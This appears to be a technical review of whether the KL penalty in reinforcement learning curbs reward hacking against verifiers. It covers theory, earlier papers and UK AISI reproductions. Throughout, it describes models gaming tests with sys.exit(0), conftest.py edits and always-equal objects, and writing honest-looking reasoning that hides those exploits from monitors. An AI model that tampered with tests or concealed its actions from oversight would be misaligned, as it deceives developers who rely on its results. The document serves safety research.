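Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general condition for when hacking increases. They model training as continuous gradient ascent, with no penalty and a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, which are the hacks. Hacks grow as a share of accepted responses when the sum of two terms is positive. The first, which they call hack bias, is proportional to the hacks' current share. The second, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when updates that favour correct responses over rejected ones also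 favour hacks over correct responses.

For a softmax over three responses (one correct, one hack and one rejected), their condition means that the hack gains share when it already has more than half. In a neural network, all responses share the same parameters, so reinforcing one response can change the probability of others. This leakage can let a hack gain share even when it has less than half. For instance, honest programs that treat a few small numbers as special cases would pass the `is_prime` tests, and reinforcing them could also make the lookup more likely.

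Moya and colleagues prove that a method using only the policy and the verifier's verdicts cannot guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct responses. They apply this result to regularisation, so it counts against relying on the KL penalty, though they make no claim about dropping it. The proof only rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible pattern of verifier errors. A penalty could still help on average if exploits are usually rarer than honest solutions under the reference model.

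### What happened without enough of a penalty

The historical support for this view comes from early work on learned rewards. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on human judgements and subtracted a KL term from the reward. They used the term to preserve variety and to keep the model within the range where the reward model was valid. In tasks where people judged only the style of a text, they also used it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

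They also ran a test without the penalty, in which the model continued passages from novels and the reward came from a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. The model learned to produce the same gibberish for different passages ("flowed instantly easily easily easily"), which the classifier rated as 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for randomness only produced other gibberish.

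*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) varied the penalty weight while training models to summarise Reddit posts. People liked the summaries better after light optimisation but less after further optimisation, even as the reward model predicted improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The most heavily optimised summaries still conveyed the gist of the posts, but many contained phrases such as "stubbornly postponees" and "pls halp".

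This is good evidence that a penalty can limit exploits of a learned reward, but I would be cautious about applying it to verifiers.

 

The over-optimised summaries came from a policy whose KL divergence from its starting model was about 250, so they were typically some 10¹⁰⁹ times more likely under that policy than under the starting model. The starting model would never have written one by chance. Training reached them through many small steps, each of which raised the reward model's score slightly. A pass-or-fail verifier gives no reward until a response passes, so the model has to produce a complete exploit before training can reinforce it. The KL penalty's best-documented success was against gradual drift, which verifiable rewards make less likely unless they give partial credit.

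Ziegler and colleagues report another case that looks more like sampling and reinforcement, though it occurred with the penalty on (β = 0.1). They trained a model to summarise news articles. The share of its summaries that opened with the article's first three words rose from 10.4% before training to 77.6% afterwards, and the trained model copied whole sentences almost all the time. They suggest that the model sometimes copied, that copied sentences were accurate, and that training therefore reinforced copying. They also suspect that labellers favoured copying because it is quick to check.

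The penalty did not prevent this takeover, but that is consistent with the view, because copying was already common. Raising its frequency from 10% to 78% adds only about 2 to its log-probability. At β = 0.1, that increase adds a penalty of about 0.2, which is small compared with the reward's initial standard deviation of 1.

### Slower discovery of everything

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied how the penalty affects exploration in a small model with 85 million parameters. They taught it to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then trained it with RL on eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct result. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model had to keep copying digits even though it had learned to stop at that point.

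Under a standard KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often rose and then fell back to its initial level. Vassoyan and colleagues think the penalty probably caused this. They compared it with a modified penalty that shrinks where the original model was uncertain. They raised their measure of certainty to the 150th power. Certainty was about 0.13 lower at critical tokens than elsewhere, so the modification removed practically all of the penalty there and kept much more of it at other tokens. With the modified penalty, the model learned faster and kept making the right choices. In a separate comparison averaged over nine random seeds, the advantage was slight and the error margins were wide.

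The standard penalty in this experiment had a coefficient of 5, which is 5,000 times R1-Zero's, though the two training setups differ too much for an exact comparison. The experiment also had no run without a penalty. It therefore suggests that a heavy penalty can undo a discovery, but does not show whether a light one can.

The penalty depends only on how much probabilities change, not on whether the change is a real improvement, such as a correct eighth digit, or an exploit, such as a lookup table. A developer who drops it to speed up learning should therefore expect exploits to spread faster too. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to accelerate improvement. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0, which removes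 the penalty. The higher reward without it could have come from honest progress or from exploits.

The KL penalty protects against exploits in particular only if it slows them more than it slows honest solutions. If it slowed both equally, it would not be much of a safeguard, since developers could train for longer. It slows exploits more when they start out rarer than honest solutions. Raising a response's probability from one in a hundred to one in two incurs a penalty of 3.9β, compared with 13.1β for raising it from one in a million to one in two.

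### Who makes this argument

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) come close to making this case in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which warns that dropping the penalty, as *GLM-4.5* and *Olmo 3* did, risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as a judge. The warning does not mention rule-based checkers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also justifies the penalty by pointing to errors in reward models. *CatalyticMLLM* kept its penalty partly to prevent exploits, but it does not argue that dropping the penalty made exploits more likely in other recipes.

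None of these works claims that removing the penalty made exploits of programmatic verifiers, such as test suites and answer checkers, easier to reach. That claim is an inference from the history of reward models and the arithmetic of GRPO, and it needs its own evidence.

### What the view predicts

Training runs that differ only in β, the weight on the KL penalty, could test whether the penalty holds exploits back. If it does, exploits should spread later under a heavier penalty, and a run with β = 0.001 should look much like one with no penalty. If it doesn't, the rate of exploits should settle at about the same level whatever the weight, perhaps after a delay. Researchers would therefore need to record when exploits spread as well as how many there are at the end. They would also need to count exploits with hidden tests, in case a penalised model exploits the verifier while its written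 reasoning describes an honest attempt.

The penalty's effect on an exploit should depend on how often the reference model already writes it, which researchers can measure by sampling that model many times before training. The penalty should make the most difference for rare exploits and very little for common ones. If most exploits that turn up in practice were common from the start, dropping the penalty could make rare exploits easier to reach and still explain little of the reward hacking that developers see.

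If researchers compare the runs after the same number of steps, the penalised model may have fewer exploits only because it has learned less of everything. It is fairer to compare the models when both solve the same share of problems without exploits. If the penalty specifically suppresses exploits, the penalised model should still have fewer of them at that point.

Finally, the runaway effect should make results vary more across random seeds when there is no penalty. If honest solutions and exploits start out about equally likely, some runs should end up almost entirely honest and others almost entirely exploiting. Runs with a substantial penalty should stay closer to the reference model's proportions.

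## The case that the penalty was never what held exploits back

The opposing view concerns where training ends up, however long it takes. A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of an exploit's rarity, so if an exploit starts out a thousand times rarer, making it common adds only about 7β to the penalty, where β is the penalty's weight. For most of the weights developers have used, that is too little to outweigh a full reward. And when an honest solution and an exploit both pass, the penalty favours the honest one only to the extent that the reference model already did.

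### How rare an exploit has to be

With rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman shows that the penalised optimum takes a very simple form. Let a be the probability that the reference model passes the verifier on some prompt, and μ the probability that the optimal policy does. Then

log( μ / (1 − μ) ) = log( a / (1 − a) ) + 1/β

In other words, the optimum adds 1/β to the log-odds of passing.

Suppose no honest solution is within reach, and the only response that passes is an exploit with a prior probability of one in a million. Its log-odds start at −13.8. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy adds 10 to that, which gives the exploit a probability of about 2%. At β = 0.072, the addition cancels the starting value and the probability is 50%. At β = 0.05, it is over 99%. Halving β from 0.108 to 0.054 is enough to raise the exploit's probability from 1% to 99%.

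The weight at which an exploit takes half the probability, with no honest solution in reach, falls slowly as the exploit gets rarer:

| Exploit's prior probability | Halfway weight, rewards of 0 and 1 | Halfway weight, GRPO's normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.145 | 0.29 |
| 1 in a million | 0.072 | 0.145 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.048 | 0.097 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.036 | 0.072 |

(The prior probability here is that of all responses that use the exploit, added together. Any particular response of a thousand tokens is far rarer than anything in the table.)

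In the middle column, the KL coefficient of 0.1 in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* is large enough to keep a one-in-a-million exploit uncommon. The 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* is too small to do this even for a one-in-a-billion exploit, and R1-Zero's 0.001 is too small to do it for any exploit worth worrying about.

An exploit can also be too rare to matter. R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million responses. An exploit that the reference model writes less than once in 5.3 million tries would probably never have appeared in that run, unless training on other responses made it more likely. The halfway weight for an exploit of that rarity is 0.065. So in a run of that size, a penalty weight below 0.065 holds back only exploits that the model would probably not have found anyway. I think this is the best argument for the view, and it applies to both of DeepSeek's published weights, which are below 0.065.

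### What the sum leaves out

GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1. The gap in advantage between a passing and a failing answer is therefore at least 2, instead of the 1 used in the formula, while the penalty stays the same. This roughly doubles the halfway weights, as the last column shows. With this normalisation, a weight of 0.1 would have the effect of 0.05 or less, so even the heaviest penalty among the recipes would be too weak to stop the one-in-a-million exploit from taking over.

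The direction of the KL penalty matters even more. Under a forward KL penalty, an exploit that is the only passing response gets about 1 − β of the probability at the optimum, almost regardless of how rare it was. The claim that a penalty suppresses rare exploits most therefore assumes reverse KL, which many GRPO runs that kept a penalty did not use.

A penalty too small to change the optimum could still change how far a run gets toward it, since training can stop long before reaching it. In the earlier example, though, a weight of 0.04 had removed only 7% of the exploit's lead by the exploit's fourth appearance.

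### The filter result

The argument so far assumed that no honest response could pass. When one can, it matters that equally rewarded responses keep the same odds relative to each other at the optimum as under the reference model, for every positive β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) therefore describes RLVR at this optimum as a filter. The penalty weight affects how often the model gives accepted responses, but not their odds relative to each other.

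The share of exploits among accepted responses depends on the prompt. On an easy problem, the reference model might write an honest solution 30% of the time and an exploit once in a million responses. Accepted responses then contain one exploit for every 300,000 honest solutions, both before training and at any penalised optimum. On a hard problem, it might write an honest solution only once in 100 million responses and an exploit still once in a million, so accepted responses contain 100 exploits for every honest solution. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy passes the hard problem almost every time, and 99% of its passes are exploits. Raising β to 0.1 cuts the pass rate to about 2%, but 99% of the passes are still exploits.

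On the hard problem, the exploit mostly replaces failures, because there were almost no honest solutions to replace. The share of honest solutions also rises, from about 0.02% at β = 0.1 to about 1% at β = 0.04. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, a lighter penalty never lowers the optimal policy's chance of an honest solution on any prompt.

The filter result holds for each prompt separately, so counting exploits over a whole run can be misleading. When the easy and hard problems are pooled, about 7 in a million accepted responses are exploits before training, because nearly all the passes come from the easy problem. At the optimum for β = 0.04, the model passes both problems and about half of the accepted responses are exploits, even though the share within each problem has not changed. Li and colleagues measure hacking prompt by prompt for this reason. In their test environment,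 filtering alone would have raised the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points.

Their environment was a very small transformer learning single-digit multiplication, with a verifier that also accepted certain wrong answers. Real training differs from the filter, partly because an update on one prompt changes the model's answers to others. In one setting, where each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, training without a penalty reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong by about 10 points from its starting level. Raising β to 0.3 eliminated that improvement, as the filter result predicts, and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that a penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach without it.

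This evidence comes from a model with about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers planted its wrong answers. It shows that a penalty can preserve the starting mix even when that mix is the worse one, but it doesn't show whether this is the more common case in large models.

### Almost zero is different from zero

The filter result holds only if β is positive. However small β is, the objective then ranks the filtered model (the reference model with its rejected responses removed) above every other policy that always passes. When β is zero, all policies that always pass tie, including one that uses the exploit every time.

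In practice a small penalty may do little to enforce that ranking. Suppose the reference model writes an honest `is_prime` function 10% of the time and the one-line lookup 0.1% of the time. The filtered model then has a divergence of 2.3, and a policy that always writes the lookup has a divergence of 6.9. At β = 0.04 the filtered model scores 0.18 higher on the objective, which is noticeable next to a reward of 1. At β = 0.001 it scores less than 0.005 higher, a difference that noise in the sampled rewards could easily outweigh.

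A network may also be unable to reach the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with strings of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts a string if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of the 27 strings. But the model he trains chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot directly match the last token to the first, though it can repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.2 the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the filtered model would have put about 49% on the other six accepted strings. At β = 0.1 the trained model put 97% on 000 alone.

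The penalty was on throughout, yet the accepted strings that were easiest to represent still crowded out the rest. An exploit such as a lookup table may be easier for a network to represent than a general solution. If so, a light penalty would not reliably keep the exploit from crowding out the general solution. This is an extrapolation from 27 strings, though. Dymetman also found a similar collapse in a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly. In that case, the training path caused the collapse, and starting from a solution found at a moderate β made it much milder.

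### What this concedes to the other side

The same mathematics supports the opposing view on two points. First, removing the penalty removes the only term in the objective that ties the mix of accepted responses to the reference model. That tie is useful on easy problems, where honest solutions start out far more common than exploits. Without it, the share of honest solutions will often still grow, but nothing in the objective requires it to.

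Second, a heavy enough penalty does work against rare exploits. Dymetman calculates that if the reference model passes a prompt 10% of the time, the optimum at a penalty weight of β = 0.23 passes it 90% of the time. If those passes are honest, the model can learn that prompt well. On another prompt, where only a one-in-a-million exploit passes, the same weight limits the exploit to about one response in 12,000. So some weights let a model improve on problems it can sometimes solve, while it keeps failing on those where only a rare exploit would pass.

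That range narrows as the honest solutions get rarer. To reach 90% on a problem that the reference model solves once in 10,000 tries, β has to fall to about 0.088, and the one-in-a-million exploit then appears in 8% of responses to its own prompt. Developers want RL to find solutions that the base model almost never writes, and a penalty that allows those will also allow exploits of similar rarity. These figures also assume a reverse KL penalty and rewards without normalisation. None of the recipes discussed earlier used a weight as heavy as 0.23, so they don't show how well such a weight would work.

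### The penalty as early stopping

The best-known experimental support for the sceptical view predates verifiable rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its verdicts, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold reward as the models moved away from their starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under RL followed

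R(d) = d · (α − b · log d)

where α and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, although the proxy's score keeps improving.

They then varied the weight of the KL penalty. The gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved. A heavier penalty made the model settle at a shorter distance, so its effect on the gold reward was like stopping the run early. At a given distance, the penalised models had higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues switched it off in all their other experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. They also note that PPO's built-in restraint on moving away from a recent version of the model seemed to limit over-optimisation better than the explicit penalty did, though they could not explain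 why.

If the penalty amounts to early stopping, a developer can replace it with a shorter run. But the recipes that dropped it were meant for long runs, and removing the penalty while training for longer is not a neutral change. Ackermann and colleagues say recent recipes abandoned the penalty because it slows training and, citing Gao and colleagues, because it may not improve performance.

Later work has extended the curve in other directions. *Direct alignment* methods train on preference data without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits them, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold reward. It predicted those judgements with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d did about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting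 scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large a divergence the preference data can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.7 more divergence. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

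When the reward is learned, this gives the penalty the clear purpose of keeping the model within the distance that the data support. A program that runs tests was not fitted to comparisons, so it has no M, and the formula can't be used to calculate how far a model may safely move.

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured doesn't carry over directly either. Their proxy gave misleading scores to unfamiliar responses, so further optimisation lowered real quality. With a pass-or-fail verifier that accepts every correct answer, the filter result rules out such a decline at the penalised optimum, because the probabilities of honest solutions and exploits on a prompt rise together. A decline can still happen in actual training, but it needs a different explanation.

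### Rewards with extreme values

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a more drastic failure is possible. They split the reward into true utility and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero and still be no more useful than the reference model.

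It does this by very occasionally producing an enormous reward. Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the reference model. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 adds the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003, so the KL penalty for the same gain shrinks as the reward errors become more extreme.

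Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in the penalty's favour. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises utility without limit. When they sampled scores from open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Yet by this theorem, light tails and independence should have prevented the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and utility are not independent in practice, since responses that a reward model greatly overrates may also be bad.

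None of this applies when the reward is either 0 or 1. Kwa and colleagues themselves say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. No rare response can earn an enormous reward, so the threshold arithmetic applies instead. To raise its average reward from almost zero to 0.5, a policy has to pass with half of its responses, and if its only way to pass is a one-in-a-million exploit, that requires a divergence of about 6.2. Their theorem could matter again for verifiers that return an open-ended number. If the reward were a program's measured speed-up, for instance, a program that tampered with the timer could report a speed-up of a million.

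### Situations the reference model has not met

The theorem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) assumes a utility between 0 and 1, so it doesn't need extreme rewards. The problem it identifies is with the reference model. A developer might hope that staying close to a pretrained model means staying close to what people would do, because the model imitates people.

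A KL penalty toward an imitator can permit behavior that the people it imitates would never show. Suppose the people in the training data never tamper with a test file, but the imitator, trained on only a finite sample, gives tampering a probability of one in 10,000. By the usual measure it is still an excellent imitation. A policy identical to the imitator incurs no penalty, but it sometimes tampers, so its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

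An imitator has to allow for more error in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could predict people's actions and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length.

1. Take any program that predicts people well, and choose a simple event that has never happened before.
2. Write a second program that makes identical predictions until the event, and afterwards predicts whatever actions bring close to the highest reward.
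3. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it starts with at least 2^−Δ of the first one's weight. No data from before the event can separate them.
4. Once the event happens, the imitator must therefore give the reward-maximising course of action a probability of about 2^−Δ or more. A policy that follows this course diverges from the imitator by no more than about Δ bits over all its later actions.

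If Δ were 20 bits, the reward-maximising course would have a prior of one in a million, and a penalty below 0.072 would let it dominate. Δ would probably be much larger for a real agent, but even at 1,000 bits the halfway weight is 0.0014, which is higher than the weight used for R1-Zero. More training data hardly helps, because although it makes the simplest event yet to happen more complex, Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

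They also fine-tuned a language model with RL, using the openly available base model Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. They report that the base model still gave some probability to simple behaviours and that the trained agent exploited this. The results were bad but not catastrophic. They take this as a sign that the theory is plausibly relevant, but say current systems are too weak to show the full failure it predicts.

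The theorem is less informative about RLVR on short problems. It proves that a high-reward policy exists close to the imitator, but GRPO can reinforce only behaviour it has sampled. A request for a primality test is also not unprecedented for a model trained on large amounts of code. The argument fits better when an agent works for a long time in an environment unlike its training data, because the reference model's probabilities there are largely guesses.

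Cohen and colleagues don't conclude that developers should drop the penalty. They argue that other measures of distance, such as total variation, do much worse at keeping unlikely actions unlikely. They propose replacing the reference model with an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do, though they know of no practical way to build one yet.

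## The case that the penalty hides exploits instead of preventing them

On this view, a KL penalty of the usual size doesn't stop a model from learning an exploit, but it changes the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The penalty applies to both the reasoning and the answer, so if the reference model reasons like an honest programmer, the penalty encourages the trained model to keep sounding like one. The trained model might discuss trial division at length and then return the one-line `is_prime` lookup.

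Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful, meaning it doesn't match what the model does. This matters because developers can use another model to monitor the reasoning for signs of cheating. Suppose two models bypass the tests on 90% of problems, but the bypass appears in the first model's reasoning in 95% of those cases and in the second's in only 5%. The monitor would flag about 86% of the first model's answers and fewer than 5% of the second's. A developer who trusted the monitor would think the second model's training had almost eliminated the exploits.

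### Reproducing a result from Anthropic

The main evidence comes from other researchers' attempt to repeat an experiment from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. In the original experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues told models about several ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or by first training the models on synthetic documents that described them. They then applied RL in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where the tricks worked. The models learned to cheat and also began to behave badly on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

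Outsiders couldn't tell how general the result was because they have neither Anthropic's models nor its training code. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom reported a reproduction with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They work on the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In June, they looked more closely at the KL penalty in *Preliminary investigation*. Both studies are forum posts, not peer-reviewed papers, although the team released its environments, many trained models and transcripts.

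The March study used two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's openly available reasoning models (20 and 120 billion). The researchers trained them on competitive programming problems and left three flaws in the tests. A model could pass by

- returning an object that claims to be equal to anything, so that every comparison with the expected answer succeeds;
- calling `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program with a success code before the tests check anything;
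- writing a `conftest.py` file, which the test framework loads, to change each reported result to "passed".

In the "prompted" setting, the researchers describe these exploits in the system prompt and ask the model not to use them. In the runs that compare reasoning, they also insist that its reasoning be faithful to its output. They removed problems that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. The trained model's own success rate is below 2%, according to the June study, so almost all the reward it can get comes from cheating.

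A response earns 1 point for putting its reasoning inside the right tags and 4 more if it passes the tests. Once the model has learned the format, every answer gets the first point, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor of 4, leaving the usual contrast between passing and failing. The training algorithm was DAPO with a KL term added back.

### The penalty did not prevent the exploits

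Golechha and colleagues trained all four models in the prompted setting with penalty weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. For Olmo 32B, they also tried a weight of 0.1 and different ways of describing the exploits. All four models learned to hack at most weights. Lower weights led to earlier and more consistent hacking, and detailed descriptions in plain English worked better than code or subtle hints.

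This is roughly what the theory of the penalised optimum predicts. An exploit that the prompt spells out presumably starts with a probability far above one in a million, and even a penalty weight of 0.1 is too small to keep such an exploit rare, especially with GRPO's normalised rewards. The penalty could therefore delay the exploit but not stop it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that, with a language model as the judge, reward hacking was about as bad with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 as with no penalty.

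The finding about speed supports the opposing view that a penalty slows exploits, but individual runs were erratic. One Olmo 32B run learned to hack and later stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero before the model learned to hack again, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

In the main sweep, Olmo 7B did not learn to hack without a penalty, the opposite of what someone worried about dropping the penalty would expect. A reader reproducing the work questioned this after seeing the model reach a 100% hacking rate within 300 steps. Golechha and colleagues replied that they had not seen this, and that different environments or settings could well change the outcome. However, another comparison in their post shows Olmo 7B hacking at similar rates with penalty weights of 0 and 0.02. A ranking of penalty weights based on one run each is weak evidence when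 repeated runs can differ this much.

The sweep also can't show whether a penalty keeps a model from discovering an exploit that it would write once in a million tries, because the prompt describes the exploits. A penalty has the best chance of helping with exploits that rare.

The researchers also tested a setting without hints in the prompt. They trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits, followed by a short stage of instruction training, and then applied RL. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers fixed the penalty weight at 0 in these runs, so the results don't compare training with and without the penalty.

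### Honest reasoning, dishonest code

The researchers found the reasoning result by reading transcripts. With a penalty, the model often spent its reasoning on a real attempt at the algorithm, then submitted an exploit. The March study compared penalty weights of 0 and 0.02 in two pairs of runs, one with Olmo 32B and one with Olmo 7B. In both pairs, the model reasoned unfaithfully more often with the penalty. Golechha and colleagues said at the time that two experiments were not enough to claim the penalty was responsible.

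UK AISI's June study repeated the comparison on Olmo 32B with three random seeds and got the same result. If there were three runs with the penalty and three without, chance alone would make all three penalised runs less faithful than the other three about one time in 20. This is decent support for a pattern the team had already noticed and set out to check, though it comes from one model in one environment.

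In a single pair of runs on Qwen2.5-32B, nearly 100% of the model's reasoning was unfaithful with the penalty, compared with about 70% without it. This again links the penalty to more unfaithful reasoning, but the penalty can't explain why the rate was already high without it. The researchers suspect that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems taught it to write honest-looking reasoning regardless of what it does next.

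There may be a second case of concealment without a penalty. Because of a configuration mistake, the team trained some models on the synthetic documents and then also put the hints in the prompt. Olmo 32B hacked in these runs without mentioning it. The March study fixes the penalty weight at 0 for the document-trained models, and if that applied here too, the penalty cannot have caused the omission. However, according to the study's summary, a penalty also led to unfaithful reasoning in the document setting, which is inconsistent with a fixed weight of 0.

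In the June study, the GPT-OSS models behaved differently again. They had learned to write two reasoning passages in a row and to describe the exploit in only one of them. The study attributes this to OpenAI's earlier training of the models. A monitor that read only the other passage would miss the exploit.

Many of the March plots measure faithfulness with a text search for words connected with hacking. As a reader pointed out, this counts a model that considers `sys.exit(0)` and rejects it as having mentioned the hack, and it can miss indirect descriptions. For the important comparisons, the researchers used a language model to judge whether the reasoning matched the behaviour. That is better, but the judge has to recognise exploits that the reasoning describes only vaguely, so it would help to know its accuracy on human-labelled examples. The hacking rates are more reliable because a program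 can detect all three exploits in the code.

### A reward for sounding like the reference model

To see how a penalty could have this effect, split a response into its reasoning c and its output a. The log-ratio inside the KL divergence splits in the same way:

log( π(c, a) / π₀(c, a) ) = log( π(c) / π₀(c) ) + log( π(a | c) / π₀(a | c) )

The tests depend only on a, but the penalty also depends on c. UK AISI therefore describes it as a hidden reward on the reasoning. In expectation, a reverse KL penalty is equivalent to giving each token an extra reward of −β · log(π/π₀). Suppose the sentence "I'll exit before the tests run" has a probability of one in 1,000 under the reference model and one in two under the trained model. At β = 0.02, the penalty for writing it is about 0.12. A sentence about the algorithm that is equally likely under both models gets no penalty.

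If the model needs the first sentence to work out the exploit, the reward for passing easily outweighs the penalty on that sentence. If it can produce the exploit without the sentence, it avoids a penalty of 0.12 by leaving it out. The researchers connect this to a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which divides the reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the reasoning. The two parts conflict when text that scores well as reasoning cannot describe the computation needed for a high-scoring output. In that case, the framework predicts unfaithful or obscure reasoning. The June study adds that a developer who never deliberately rewards reasoning can still create such a conflict with a KL penalty.

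It lays out the resulting predictions roughly as follows:

| Exploit available | Model can hack without reasoning about it | KL penalty | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | No hacking |
| Yes | No | Either | Hacks and says so |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hacks and hides it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Hacks and says so by default, though the reasoning can drift |

The Olmo 32B runs match the last two rows. Qwen fits the last row badly, because its reasoning was mostly unfaithful even without a penalty. The second row is still a prediction, because all three exploits were easy enough to use without thinking.

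A reader's experiment on one of the released models confirms that the reasoning helped somewhat with solving the problem but contributed nothing to the exploit. The reader deleted the reasoning entirely and had the model continue from there. The model still hacked in 20 of 20 samples, even though its attempts to solve the actual problem failed.

More capable models may not need to reason about such exploits either. When the June study gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini tasks with known exploits and did not let them reason first, they could almost always produce the exploit. According to the study, this measures ability, and these models would not usually choose to cheat. The study also cites Emmons and colleagues, who found that models have more trouble evading a monitor when an exploit is hard enough to require written reasoning.

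The penalty also gains weight relative to the reward as more answers pass during training. When only one answer in a group of 16 passes, training strongly reinforces everything in it, including the reasoning. When 15 pass, each has an advantage of only 0.26, but β stays the same. A model might therefore discover an exploit by reasoning about it, then later drop the reasoning and keep the exploit. The researchers suggest that companies look for this sequence in their training records.

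### Why the effect may depend on how GRPO applies the penalty

The hidden-reward account is incomplete. When a model hides an exploit behind innocent-looking reasoning, the reasoning incurs a small KL penalty but the exploit incurs a large one, because the reference model rarely calls `sys.exit(0)` after an honest attempt. The penalty favours hiding the exploit only if the total for reasoning and exploit together is lower than it would be if the reasoning stated the exploit openly.

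Suppose the reference model plans an exploit in its reasoning in one of 1,000 responses and then carries it out half the time. Suppose it also writes the exploit after ordinary reasoning in one of 100,000 responses. Planned exploits are then 50 times as common as unplanned ones. The penalised optimum keeps the relative odds of equally rewarded responses, so 98% of the exploits there would also be planned. If the reference model instead wrote the exploit after one in 100 ordinary chains of reasoning, about 95% of exploits at the optimum would be unplanned. The penalty therefore preserves whatever the reference model tends to write before an exploit, and doesn't favour concealment in general. Researchers could measure that tendency by sampling the reference model before training.

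In the AISI runs, however, the KL term was in the loss, as is usual in GRPO. With that placement, a sentence that plans the exploit is penalised for being unusual and gets no credit for making the exploit less surprising later. The concealment may therefore come partly from where GRPO puts the penalty, and the effect could shrink or even reverse if the same penalty were part of the reward. This is an inference from the mathematics of the two placements, but it would be simple to test. The direction of the penalty could also contribute. The researchers describe theirs as a reverse KL, "like in GRPO", but GRPO's usual code in effect applies a forward KL, which particularly discourages abandoning the reference model's normal reasoning.

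The June study shows that the KL divergence on reasoning tokens was much smaller when the reasoning was unfaithful. This is consistent with the study's explanation, but reasoning that looks honest would stay close to a reference model whose reasoning also looks honest, whatever caused it.

At β = 0.02, the KL term made up only about 2–3% of the total loss, which seems surprisingly small for so clear an effect. The researchers cite Vassoyan and colleagues for the claim that as little as 1% is enough to constrain exploration. But that paper reports coefficients of 5 and 10 for its small addition model and contains no such percentage, so it isn't evidence that a 2% share is enough. A simpler explanation is that once the exploit no longer depends on the reasoning, even a small penalty can change the reasoning a lot, because doing so hardly lowers the reward.

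### Other explanations

UK AISI considers other possible causes of the same behaviour. The first is habit, since a model that has learned from thousands of honest solutions may keep writing them regardless of what it submits. This is plausible for Qwen, but habit alone cannot explain why Olmo 32B described its hacks when there was no penalty.

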